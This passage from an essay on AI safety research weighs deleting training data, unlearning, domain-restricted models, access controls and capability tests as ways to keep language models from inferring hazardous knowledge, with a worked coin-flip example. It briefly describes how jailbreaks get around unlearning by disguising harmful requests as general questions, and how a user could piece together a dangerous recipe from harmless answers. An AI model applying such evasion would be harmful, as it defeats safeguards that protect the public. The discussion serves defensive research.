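Blocking Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis with an inventory would require removing a few dozen articles, either those on fish oil and blood or those linking blood to Raynaud's disease, and any other text that makes the same points. A sample would require giving up a whole subject, either the effects of fish oil or the disease itself, to prevent one conclusion. The sample could not come from textbooks on the conclusion, because in 1986 nobody had connected fish oil with the disease.

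The usual retain set makes matters worse, since its harmless documents from neighbouring subjects may include the premises.

### Ten thousand coin flips

An inventory does worst against induction, where thousands of documents each contribute a little evidence. Suppose the secret is the bias of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and 10,000 documents each report one flip. As in the coin task, the bias is either 70% or 80%, and the reader knows this and starts with even odds. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/8 and a tail by 3/2, so on average one flip adds

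0.7 × ln(7/8) + 0.3 × ln(3/2) ≈ 0.028

to the natural logarithm of the odds. The unit is the nat, which is to natural logarithms what the bit is to base 2. After k flips, the typical odds in favour of the true bias are about e^(0.028k) to 1.

The third column gives these odds for a reader who uses every flip perfectly. The last column gives them for a reader who extracts only a tenth as much from each flip.

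| Documents deleted | Flips left | Odds, ideal reader | Odds, reader at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | over 10¹²² to 1 | 1.7 trillion to 1 |
| 95% | 500 | 1.3 million to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |

These are typical values, and luck matters when few flips remain. With 100 flips left, the ideal reader would favour the true bias about 89% of the time, and with 10 left, about 62%.

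Even a filter that caught 95% of the documents would leave the ideal reader practically certain. To hold the odds at 3 to 1, the developer could leave at most 39 flips, regardless of the size of the corpus. With 10 million flips, the developer would have to find and delete all but 39, even though no document is more hazardous than any other.

Real models fall far short of ideal readers, as the coin task showed. The last column is only a guess at how to represent this, but it suggests that heavy deletion may work against a weak reader where it would fail against a strong one. This is a reason for some optimism about current models, though less so as models improve. The reader in the example also knew there were only two possible answers, and a model without that hint has more to work out.

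Gradient ascent would be an odd choice in this case. A model's loss on the flips is lowest when its predicted probability of heads matches the share of heads in the data. Ascent raises the loss, so it pushes the prediction further off in whichever direction it already errs. The models in the coin task overstated the bias, so ascent on a representative set of flips would at first raise their predicted probability of heads.

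Treating the forget set as a sample looks more promising here when combined with a method that scrambles the model's activations. All 10,000 documents name the same coin, so a few hundred might be enough to make the model useless on anything about that coin, including its bias. The model would then also fail on harmless questions about the coin. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the study of invented authors suggests that forgetting may not extend beyond the examples in the forget set.

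If such a forget set did work, it would have to be built differently for deduction and induction. When a conclusion follows from a few premises in unrelated fields, it makes sense to list every document, because there are few of them and they share no topic. For thousands of small hints about one named thing, a sample is more suitable. The hardest hazards to cover would be those with thousands of hints and no common name, though judging by the mixture task, models also have more trouble inferring these.

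### What researchers recommend

Bogen and colleagues make the most general case against relying on removal. They argue that a developer can remove discrete pieces of data before training but cannot target a pattern that the model learns across many pieces. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a specific number even if the developer deleted every document containing it. A model may also infer a patient's illness from the records of similar people and a few details in the prompt, without having seen that patient's records. This second example is an inductive inference about a private fact, and the people whose records support it may all have consented to their use.

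They think any choice of what to remove will tend to be too narrow, so the model can still infer the conclusion, or too broad, so it also loses useful knowledge. They think technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon. They recommend that nobody expect a model that can do "everything but X", noting that a toaster cannot design a weapon but cannot do much besides make toast. They recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps.

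This argument is convincing against guarantees but less so against broad removal, which they treat mainly as a loss. The broad filter that O'Brien and colleagues used left scores on general tests unchanged. Removing too much may be acceptable when a hazard's premises all lie within one specialised field.

Researchers who filter whole fields take that position. It answers the four-step argument because the developer no longer has to list the routes, unless some route lies wholly outside the field. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) goes further. The developer names a domain to keep, such as medicine, and the model forgets everything else. This made the model harder to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safeguards. Ordinary unlearning targets a harmful region, so a jailbreak can get around it by disguising a harmful request as a general question. That disguise doesn't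 work if the model has also forgotten how to answer general questions.

In principle this also covers hazards that nobody has thought of, provided they require information from outside the kept domain. It does not prevent hazardous combinations within that domain, so medicine would be a bad domain to keep if the worry is biology. The model also doesn't completely forget everything else. Its scores on general tests stayed above chance, apparently because some of the questions resemble medical text in the model's internal representations. The resulting model is more specialized than most developers want.

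Others would let the model keep the knowledge but control who can use it. Lee and colleagues take this view with Token Inoculation, and Barez and colleagues suggest access controls that depend on context, since details of a security flaw that a defender needs may be dangerous in other hands. Supporters of this approach have said little about its advantage for documents that are hazardous only together. A program that reads one text at a time would miss the premises in the training documents, since no single document contains the conclusion, but it could catch the conclusion in the model's answer.

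The advantage disappears if the user does the last step. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has a recipe for a dangerous molecule except for one piece, such as the details of a single reaction. If they asked the model for it, the answer would be as harmless as any document in the corpus, and the user would combine it with the rest of the recipe.

A last group would test what the model can do instead of auditing the list. Barez and colleagues want evaluators to check how the knowledge that remains could combine to recreate a harmful ability, for instance whether a model can rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. This does not conflict with Yoon and colleagues' distrust of tests of a model's output, because the two groups address different concerns. A person who never agreed to the use of their records cares whether the records influenced the model, while someone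 worried about a weapon cares whether the model can help to make one, regardless of which documents taught it.

A test of ability has a practical advantage over a blocking set because the tester does not need to know any of the routes to the dangerous conclusion. The tester does have to know the conclusion and keep the test just as secret. The test will still detect a model that reaches the conclusion by a route nobody had listed, as long as the tester allows the model the same time, tools and written reasoning that a determined user would.
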